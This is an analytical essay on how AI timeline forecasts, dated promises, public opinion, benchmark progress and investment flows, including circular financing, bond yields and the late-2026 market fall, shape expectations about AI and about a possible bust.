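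UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no forecast. All participants then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

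The three groups combined were more concerned about technological unemployment than the fourth. But they were no more in favour of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining, and people who read an earlier date were generally no more concerned than those who read a later one. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about losing their own jobs, perhaps because it seemed more credible. Menon and Zhang did not test that explanation. With about 610 people in each group, an effect can be statistically significant in one group and just miss significance in another by chance, so this result does not show that distant dates worry people more.

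Zhang's earlier *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) similarly describes three experiments in which warnings about automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers. People who know the field are apparently no easier to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with experience or training in machine learning rated statements about AI before and after a short reading, and none of the readings changed their beliefs significantly.

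All of these experiments tested the effect of a few minutes of reading. Years of headlines could have a larger effect. Participants who followed the news had also probably seen similar forecasts already, so one more would change their views less. Newer experiments may help. A team at Cornell University plans to test 1,500 people in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, and another team will use *Anticipating AI* to study how beliefs about AI's progress affect what people decide to learn.

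Repeated surveys of the same people also suggest that the public's expectations change slowly. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, rose the most, from 7.50 to 7.89. AI improved a great deal in those months, so the experts may have been responding to the technology itself.

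Many Americans are worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64 percent of US adults held that view, while 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September poll in which 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Yet few Americans consider technology the country's most important problem. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, only about 0.6 percent named computers or advancing technology during 2025, whereas forecasters who followed AI closely had expected 2 percent.

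### The record of dated promises

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Computers did reach that level, but it took 39 years, almost four times as long as predicted.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts. If forecasters had been tracking real progress, the predicted wait should have shrunk over the years. A date about 20 years away is also convenient for forecasters, because it is close enough to interest an audience but too far off to be proved wrong soon.

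Beating, whose data on AI funding appeared on Huxiu, collected 239 public promises and predictions with a target year, made by researchers, entrepreneurs and governments since 1958. It reports that about 10 percent came true on time. The right denominator for that figure is the 124 promises with a verdict:

| Outcome | Promises | Share of those judged |
|---|---|---|
| Kept on time | 13 | 10% |
| Kept late | 5 | 4% |
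| Kept in part | 17 | 14% |
| Not kept | 89 | 72% |

The other 115 have no verdict, presumably because most of their dates have not arrived. Dividing the 13 by all 239 gives only 5 percent, but that would mean counting promises as failures before they were due.

The five promises kept late took between 1.8 and 3.7 times as long as stated. For the 89 still unkept, the typical wait is already 3.7 times the promised one. Beating concludes that when someone in AI promises a result in three years, it may take ten or more.

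That rule fits driverless cars better than it fits AI in general. Self-driving accounts for 95 of the 239 promises, of which companies have kept six. Musk alone made 78 promises, mostly about self-driving, driverless taxis and humanoid robots. Ford said in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals by 2021, but in 2022 it and Volkswagen closed the company developing the technology for them. General Motors said in 2017 that it would run driverless taxis in several cities by 2019, but it didn't begin charging passengers in San Francisco until June 2022. A laboratory that wants a higher score on a mathematics test doesn't have to satisfy regulators, build vehicles or handle rare situations on real roads, as a car company does, so its forecasts might well have a better record.

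### Current forecasts and their definitions

Forecasters often use the same word for different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish the first system with a given ability, the wide use of such systems, and measurable effects on society. Decades can separate these stages. Productivity across manufacturing took two to four decades to rise after electricity reached American factories, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

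The table compares the main forecasts. For the researcher survey, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Epoch AI evaluated the online survey, whose 421 participants were mostly early in their careers and came largely through a newsletter and social media posts about AI.

| Forecaster | Event | When asked | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI more intelligent than any single human | Late 2024 | End of 2025 |
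| Amodei | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | January 2025 | 2026 or 2027 |
| Some laboratory leaders, reported by Sarma and colleagues | AGI, by varying definitions | Early 2026 | Within one to four years |
| Online survey of AI followers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Around the start of 2025 | 50% by 2030 |
| Prediction markets, reported by Sarma and colleagues | AGI, by varying definitions | Early 2026 | Central estimates in the 2030s |
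| Researchers | Unaided machines outperform humans at every task | 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2023 | 50% by 2116 |
| Superforecasters on the institute's panel | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
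| Experts on the same panel | The same | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |

Musk's date has passed without any general agreement that such a system exists. Amodei's period runs for another year.

The two answers from Grace and colleagues' survey are 69 years apart, although machines that can do every task could also do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time it takes the economy to adopt a technology. But Grace and colleagues asked when full automation would be possible, not when employers would adopt it. Much of the gap must therefore come from the wording, so it is unwise to treat 2047 as a precise estimate.

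The panel's date of 2050 also sounds earlier than it is. Its typical expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and offered 2050 as the middle date only for that case. For an overall chance of 50 percent, one needs the date by which 62.5 percent of that case's probability has accumulated, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The panel put the 50 percent point at 2050 and the 75 percent point at 2065, so the date would be about 2057. (This treats the typical answers to separate questions as one person's forecast, so it is only approximate.)

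In a 2025 survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three quarters of the researchers who answered thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. They could still expect AGI fairly soon by some other method. They might also give scaling a 10 percent chance or more of succeeding, which would be high enough to matter for planning.

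Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts have moved closer with every method. Between Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the expected wait for some versions of AGI has fallen from 50 years to five. The change is smaller across different expert surveys. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports that in 2012 and 2013, half of respondents expected machines to be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2040, then about 27 years away. The median dates in the 2023 researcher survey and the 2026 panel were both 24 years away at the time. The surveys used different definitions and asked different people, but on this evidence the typical expert has continued to expect AGI in about a generation.

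The public has given fewer dates. In Sweden, many respondents to the survey in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away, which is close to the expert surveys' estimates but much later than the laboratories' dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a narrower question about when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80 percent success rate. The median answer was 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2037 from the American public.

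Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mostly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than on how soon it would arrive. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, expect transformative effects to take decades however capable the systems become. *Lab vs. Life* points out that before ChatGPT, most people would have considered even that forecast fast.

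### Do incentives favour short forecasts?

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, argued in the essay *The AI Timelines Scam* that social and financial pressures push forecasts of AGI towards early dates. If an urgent problem and a distant one are both possible, Taylor wrote, nearly all the effort goes to the urgent one, so people who want money or attention do better by saying that AGI is near. To show how widespread such beliefs were, Taylor cited a survey in which most technology executives expected machines to overtake humanity within about ten years.

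Taylor also argued that the field discouraged correction. When Marcus criticised deep learning in public, other researchers complained about his tone and about who deserved credit. This suggested to Taylor that they wanted to settle such disagreements among themselves. Some people who expected AGI soon also kept their reasons secret because they feared that sharing them might help somebody build it, so outsiders could neither check the argument nor count it as evidence.

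The blogger Scott Alexander replied that businesses probably were too optimistic, but that this was not evidence about when AGI would come. He said that most of the people he knew who expected it soon worked for non-profit organisations, and that one could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards late dates. Another commenter described such a bias among academics, many of whom remembered the AI winters, feared that hype would again damage their credibility and funding, and so regarded a late date as the scientifically respectable one. The commenter listed public statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Brooks that AGI was far away.

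Taylor accepted that people also face pressure towards mainstream opinions, and wanted both kinds of pressure taken into account. That is sensible, but nobody in the discussion had a way to measure either. If a speaker gains from predicting an early date, that is a good reason to ignore the speaker's confidence and ask for the evidence, but not to pick a later date. Taylor conceded that the essay would have been very different, or would not have existed, if the technical case for AGI arriving soon had seemed strong.

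Sarah Constantin, who was applying deep learning professionally, commented under the essay that informed people knew public opinion would turn against AI and research funding would fall with it, though nobody knew when. Six years later, Constantin returned to the discussion and admitted to having been "way too bearish" about AI's everyday practical and economic effects. The enthusiasts of 2019 had been right about the direction, whatever their motives. Taylor also admitted to underestimating the progress, but still expected no runaway self-improvement by 2037, which had been the essay's main target.

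### Forecasts that were too slow

Epoch AI compared forecasts for the end of 2025 with results on tests of research engineering, software repair, computer security, everyday computer use and hard mathematics.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Middle forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
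| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were close on three of the five tests, somewhat too high on software repair and much too low on computer security. Their largest error was underestimating revenue, although they were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else. This was partly because they started from an outdated figure. The true figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion. Since sales are evidence of use outside the laboratory, the forecasters underestimated more than test scores.

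These results are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because people can expect the same score on a mathematics test and disagree about how much closer it brings AI that can do any job. Participants who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted test results about as well as those who expected it sooner. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the group's accurate forecasts would, on a naive reading, suggest that AI is on track for the group's expected date of 2030.

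Progress in 2026 was faster still. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports 97.6 percent on a revised version. ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a model can work out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. The best-known model of May 2025 scored 3 percent, according to Chollet and colleagues in *ARC-AGI-2*, and by November 2026 the best result was 95.8 percent. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, puts models into unfamiliar games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported that people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1 percent. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives a score of 79 percent eight months later, and another model reached 100 percent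 with a setup adapted to it.

Models also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Simon and Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. Their prediction was far too early, but anyone who concluded from its failure that computers would never do this was also wrong.

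Experts have underestimated progress over just a few months. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the longest software task AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours at the time. A new model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The measure comes from METR and has critics. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, who argues that one cannot draw meaningful conclusions from it because too many errors compound. Such criticism applies more to the exact number of hours than to the proofs, which other people can check line by line.

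People can also criticize a forecast as too slow before anyone knows whether it is right. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* accuses the funder Open Philanthropy of relying in 2020 on a badly reasoned estimate that AGI was about 30 years away. That estimate pointed to around 2050, the year the expert panel chose in 2026.

### Test scores and users with few records

Hanson asked what an ordinary firm can learn from its own data, and these achievements are only a partial answer. A mathematical problem contains everything needed to solve it, while the shop's 104 weeks of sales contain no information about next week's roadworks or a competitor's price cut. Developers can also train a model on millions of attempted proofs, because a program can immediately check whether each argument is valid. The shop gets only one new result a week, which is partly due to chance.

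The ARC puzzles seem closer to the ice cream shop's problem, because the solver has to learn from a handful of examples. High scores on them are strong evidence against the view that neural networks always need thousands of examples to learn something new. But each puzzle follows an exact rule, so one example can eliminate a wrong guess, while a week of poor ice cream sales eliminates almost no explanations. Even a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would still have only two summers of sales to compare.

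More capable models could also help the shop by doing work that would otherwise require a specialist. A model might flag the weeks when the ice cream sold out, combine the sales data with weather records, and try a regression, boosted trees and a pretrained table model in one afternoon.

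## How funding decisions shape expectations

AI companies need a great deal of money to develop more capable models, and they raise much of it by describing what those models will do. When they succeed, other people take the amount raised as a sign that the description is credible, which makes it easier to raise more. This process can also reverse. In August 2025, after a poorly received model release and the widely repeated claim that 95 percent of AI pilots fail, Lichtenberg (2025) wrote in *‘It’s almost tragic’* that the backlash was validating what Marcus had been saying for years. But investors' pessimism is no more reliable than their enthusiasm as evidence about a technology.

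### Claims that attract money

In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures looked at 2,830 European start-ups classified as AI companies and found no evidence in about 40 percent of them that AI mattered to the product. Start-ups with the label raised 15 to 50 percent more money per round than other technology companies. Some of this premium may be justified, since developing AI requires expensive staff and computers. The comparison covers all the labelled start-ups, so it doesn't show how much extra money went to the 40 percent. In many cases the label came from a business database rather than the founders.

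A study of the dot-com boom comes closer to isolating the effect of a label. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau found in 2001 that companies that added ".com" to their names gained about 74 percent in value relative to the market over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet.

In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (2024), Hao Peng and colleagues found that funded research grant applications to a Danish foundation and two US government agencies contained more promotional words than unfunded ones. These words typically made up about 1 percent of an application and were more common near its beginning and end. In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (2024), Qiu, Peng and colleagues estimated that the odds of funding can rise by more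 than 50 percent from the lowest to the highest use of these words. For an applicant with a 20 percent chance of funding, odds 50 percent higher mean a chance of about 27 percent.

*Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) examined 901,717 abstracts of successful applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found that applicants described their work in increasingly promotional and emotional terms between 1985 and 2020.

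These studies mostly cover biomedical research, and they do not show that promotional words cause applications to be funded. An applicant with an unusually original idea has good reason to call it "novel", and Peng and colleagues found that applications with more promotional language tended to be more innovative. But funders will find the wording hard to rely on, because anyone can copy it.

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes something similar among AI founders. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026), he recalls that the people pitching start-ups used to be committed outsiders, but that in the last few years more of them were good storytellers looking for quick money. This is one investor's impression, and it is awkward for investors because they chose which of these founders to fund.

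### What a grant or an investment reveals

An expert's decision to spend money is stronger evidence of their beliefs than a forecast, because a wrong decision is costly. But it may show only that the expert thinks success is likely enough to justify the price. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for a stake that will be worth $50 billion if a company builds general AI and nothing if it fails. The investment breaks even at a 2 percent chance of success. The purchase shows that the investor puts the chance above 2 percent, but not that the investor expects the company to build general AI.

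In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory barely a year old. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation wrote that it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership rather than the money, because it hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety. The year before, Karnofsky had estimated a chance of 10 percent or more that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. Someone could make both the grant and the forecast while thinking that such AI would probably not arrive by 2036.

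That spring, the blogger Ben Hoffman pointed out that $30 million was little to OpenAI, whose backers had pledged $1 billion. He argued that OpenAI must therefore have been getting something else from the deal, most obviously the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI risk. If so, much of what OpenAI received was the signal the grant sent. Outsiders could easily misread that signal, since a grant made out of concern about a technology looks much like a bet on its success.

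Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019 could have made sense even to a company that thought artificial general intelligence very unlikely. Microsoft was worth about $1 trillion, so it was risking about 0.1% of its value. It also became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing, so it could expect to get some of the money back. But OpenAI announced that the money would help it build artificial general intelligence, which made the investment sound like a large company's endorsement of that goal.

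### Why rivals spend too

Another reason for the investment became public only in 2024, through a US court case against Google. Six weeks before the deal, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, that he was "very, very worried" about the gap between Microsoft and Google in training large models. He thought Microsoft was several years behind. Because Microsoft was partly reacting to Google, an observer in 2019 would have been wrong to treat the two companies' spending as independent evidence of the technology's promise.

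An invented example shows how far such reactions can go. Two companies each decide whether to spend $100 billion on data centres. Each thinks the spending has a 20 percent chance of leading to general AI worth $900 billion, which they would share equally if both spent. A company that doesn't spend loses an existing business worth $300 billion if its rival succeeds. The table gives one company's average gain or loss, in billions of dollars.

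| | The rival spends | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The company spends | −10 | +80 |
| The company holds back | −60 | 0 |

Each company does better by spending, whatever its rival does. Both therefore spend, and each can expect to lose $10 billion, although both would have been better off holding back. An outsider who sees $200 billion going into data centres might conclude that the companies are nearly certain of success, when each thinks failure is four times as likely as success.

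Mark Zuckerberg described Meta's choice in similar terms in September 2025, saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. Big Technology Podcast introduced an interview with Cahn as partly about why the pursuit of AGI keeps companies spending. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Cliff* (Etter, 2026), Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were on course to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. Some of that spending serves customers who are already waiting for computing power, so not all of it is a bet on AGI.

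### Headlines about the sum

Most people hear about funding decisions through a number in a headline. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced at the White House that their Stargate project intended to invest $500 billion in US data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Within hours, Elon Musk said they did not have the money, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied. The $500 billion was the amount they intended to invest, but a reader could easily mistake it for money already raised.

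Writers compare AI spending with the cost of earlier large projects. Etter sets a projected $1.019 trillion of worldwide AI spending in 2026 beside the Manhattan Project ($36 billion in 2025 dollars), the Apollo programme ($309 billion) and the US interstate highways ($580 billion). *‘Bigger than a Breadbox’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) compares AI spending with railways, canals and electrification. These comparisons measure cost, but they suggest that AI belongs among the great achievements. They also put a worldwide total beside single national projects from times when the economy was much smaller.

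News about share prices works in the same way. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026) noted that a trillion one-dollar bills laid end to end would reach past the sun. It valued the company at $1.75 trillion by multiplying the closing price by all of its shares, but Anthropic had sold only about 5 percent of them. Buyers and sellers of that small part set the price, and a much larger sale might have fetched less per share. It is hard to say how much such coverage changes expectations of AI, since the experiments on public opinion tested forecasts rather than sums of money.

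### Borrowers who need the forecast to come true

A company that pays for data centres out of its profits can afford to wait if demand grows slowly, but a borrower has to make payments on fixed dates. Suppose a data-centre company borrows $10 billion at 7 percent to buy chips, and repays it in equal instalments over the five years for which the chips are useful. It has to pay about $2.4 billion a year. If its forecast is right except that customers arrive two years late, the company has to find nearly $5 billion before it earns anything.

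Borrowing for AI has grown quickly. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That would be over twice the previous year's amount and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Each loan adds to the number of people who would lose money if expectations fell. Even if they are honest, these people may give optimistic forecasts more publicity than pessimistic ones.

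Some AI financing is circular. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a cloud company, which spends all of it on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, and the cloud company can cite a $10 billion investment from an expert in the field. Both figures look like evidence of demand, although no outside customer has paid for anything. The deal may still turn out well if such customers come later.

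Spending commitments can raise a supplier's share price before any money arrives. On 10 September 2025 Oracle's shares rose 36 percent after it reported an enormous increase in signed contracts. Much of the increase came from OpenAI, which had reportedly agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing over five years, or $60 billion a year, several times OpenAI's revenue at the time. In *Game over, man*, Marcus (2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 Oracle's shares had fallen about 61 percent since he called that deal the peak of the bubble.

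### Reading AI forecasts from bond yields

Share prices show what investors expect particular companies to earn. Some economists have turned to government bonds to find out whether investors expect AI to transform the whole economy. The reasoning starts from a standard formula, here in simplified form:

r = ρ + θ × g + p

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would make savings worthless. People who expect to be much richer, or to die soon, have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. If ρ is 1 percent, θ is 1, g is 2 percent and p is zero, the interest rate is 3 percent. If people came to expect growth of 10 percent, the rate would be 11 percent. In January 2023, Trevor Chow,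 Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this argument to conclude that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within about 30 years, because long-term rates were low.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked instead at how yields, the returns that bond buyers earn, changed around the releases of major AI models. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. By the formula, investors had either lowered their expectations of growth or come to think extreme outcomes, whether extinction or a world of plenty, were less likely. The changes around releases in 2023 and 2024 added up to a fall of about 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was about 4.25 percent. With θ at 1, that would mean investors expected growth to be 1.5 points lower every year, which is a large change in expectations for a few product launches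 to cause.

In a revised version, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) extended the sample to 30 releases by four laboratories up to December 2025. Yields fell mostly around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, according to a crowd forecast. This is hard to reconcile with investors losing faith in AI, which should have lowered yields around bad news. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a commentary on the earlier version, also questions whether falling yields have to mean lower hopes for growth. People may expect AI's gains to go mainly to the owners of AI companies and save more in case they lose their jobs, though the yields alone cannot confirm this.

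The choice of model releases also affects the result. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reproduced the original result but found the opposite pattern for open-weight models, which anyone can download, with yields rising by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical release. Across both kinds of model, the total effect was much smaller and hard to distinguish from zero. Investors may see the two kinds differently, but a result that depends this much on the sample is weak evidence of what they believe about transformative AI.

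Interest rates have also become harder to interpret. By late 2026 government bond yields in several rich countries were near their highest in two decades. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes much of the rise to energy prices, the conflict in the Middle East and worries about public debt. It adds that AI investment may be pushing up rates by increasing the demand for capital. Rates could then rise because companies borrow to build data centres, even if no bond buyer expects AI to change anything.

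### The market in November 2026

On 9 November the Bank of England published remarks by its governor, Andrew Bailey, who saw risks to financial stability if markets were overvaluing the returns on AI or if profits arrived late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Bailey also credited AI investment with helping the British economy. The Bank's report of 26 November describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others, though it doesn't predict that a loss will happen.

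Fund managers had grown more cautious about technology stocks. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) reports the results of Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers, conducted from 6 to 12 November. Of the respondents, 38 percent thought companies were investing too much in AI, and 52 percent expected at least one large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months. The share of managers holding more technology stock than their benchmark, minus the share holding less, fell from 37 to 12 percent, the steepest monthly drop since 2006.

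More fund managers were still overweight in technology stocks than underweight. They kept only 3.6 percent of their assets in cash, less than the month before, and just 3 percent predicted a recession, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).

*The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) reports that by 13 November shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, had fallen 29 percent in six months. Oracle had fallen 35 percent and the data-centre company CoreWeave 54 percent. The article attributes the falls partly to two events that had little to do with what AI can do. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over personal conduct, and the governing party had lost ground in the US midterm elections.

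Six days later, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most in any stock-market listing so far. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at $97.17, up 17 percent, while the main US indexes fell more than 2 percent to seven-month lows. Gulf News puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier. Investors were paying about 26 times what the company would earn in revenue over a full year at that rate, so the price still depended on much more growth.

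### Marcus and Cahn on the same fall

Marcus saw the fall as confirming warnings he had been giving since August 2023. He argued then that companies training similar models on similar data would have no lasting advantage over one another, so competition would lower prices and leave little profit. He still thinks the models are too unreliable and too poor at following instructions to earn back the trillions that companies are investing. He also argued that Nvidia had been funding the boom by financing its own customers, and that Huang's temporary successor would probably be more careful.

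On 16 November Marcus wrote that the bubble seemed to have burst, and doubted that Anthropic's finances justified the price it sought. He left open whether it would find enough buyers, and it did. His argument about Nvidia's caution also became weaker when the company reinstated Huang a week later. Marcus concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected. But one successful listing doesn't refute his main point that these companies lack steady profits, because selling shares can't replace those profits.

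Cahn, an AI investor, agrees with much of this. Cahn thought that spending on data centres was unsustainable, that the financing was too circular, and that share prices had probably only begun to fall. But Cahn disagrees about the technology, which "has never been stronger". The examples, all from the previous six months, include designing chips and circuit boards, doing battery research at the level of a doctoral student, and making computer games that people play for hours. Companies that build products on the models could improve those products just by switching to the newest model.

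Several of these examples come from demonstrations or from companies that Cahn's firm has funded, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled test. But people with less to gain support the general point. The Bank of England, which has no AI products to sell, also reports that the abilities of leading models kept growing in the second half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in the weeks when the market was falling. Marcus's case that the companies are overvalued does not depend on the models being poor, and it would be stronger without that claim.

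Neither is a reliable guide to timing. Cahn's *AI in 2026*, published in December 2025, predicted a year of delays for data centres and AGI, along with faster adoption by users. Adoption rose, but progress on hard problems in mathematics was far from delayed. Cahn now hopes for visible benefits in 2027 but admits that this may be "too early yet again".

### Prices, capability and small users

A company's share price can fall while its products improve, because the price depends on future profits and on how investors value them. If next year's profit is D, investors want a yearly return of k, and they expect profits to grow by h a year for ever, a simple formula gives the company's value:

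value = D / (k − h)

A company with a profit of $10 billion, a required return of 8 percent and growth of 4 percent is worth $250 billion. If interest rates rise and investors want 9 percent, it is worth $200 billion, or 20 percent less, even though the technology hasn't changed. If competition halves its profits instead, it is worth $125 billion. Both were plausible in 2026, when interest rates were rising and AI companies were cutting prices.

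Competition among generative AI companies gives customers more for their money, though it is bad for the companies' owners. Marcus lists lower prices and more competition among the signs that generative AI is failing financially. If an assistant that writes letters and tidies records is worth $50 a month to a shop, a price cut from $30 to $10 doubles the shop's gain from $20 to $40, while the supplier loses two thirds of its income from that customer.

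A crash could still hurt small users. If investors have been covering part of the cost of each answer, prices may have to rise once they stop. Cahn also expects many start-ups to fail, because they have few staff to lay off and spend nearly all their money on computing. A clinic that uses a start-up's service to sort its messages could lose that service at short notice. The clinic can protect itself by keeping its labelled messages to test a replacement, or by running an open model on its own computer, which will keep working whatever happens to the developer.

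Many methods that help people with little data cost far less than the investments that make headlines. A university can afford to train a leading model for spreadsheet data, for example, and could keep doing so after a funding crash. The most expensive advances may help these users less, because a more capable model still has only their few records to learn from.

### What this does to Hanson's bust

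Higher share prices were a poor choice among the early signs of transformation that Hanson looked for, because they rise with people's expectations and so are part of the loop. New revenue is a better sign, though some of it comes from start-ups spending their investors' money on other companies' models. Anthropic's twelvefold growth in a year is the sort of sign he could not find in 2016. But its quarterly revenue of $17 billion is less than 0.1% of world output, which is still small compared with his standard of a substantial part of the world economy.

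Hanson expected a bust because he thought neural networks suited too few problems to justify the excitement. The dangers in November 2026 were debt, circular deals and competition between suppliers of very similar models, which could ruin investors even if the models suited nearly every problem. If the boom ends this way, Hanson will have been right about the bust, but it will not support his reason for expecting one.
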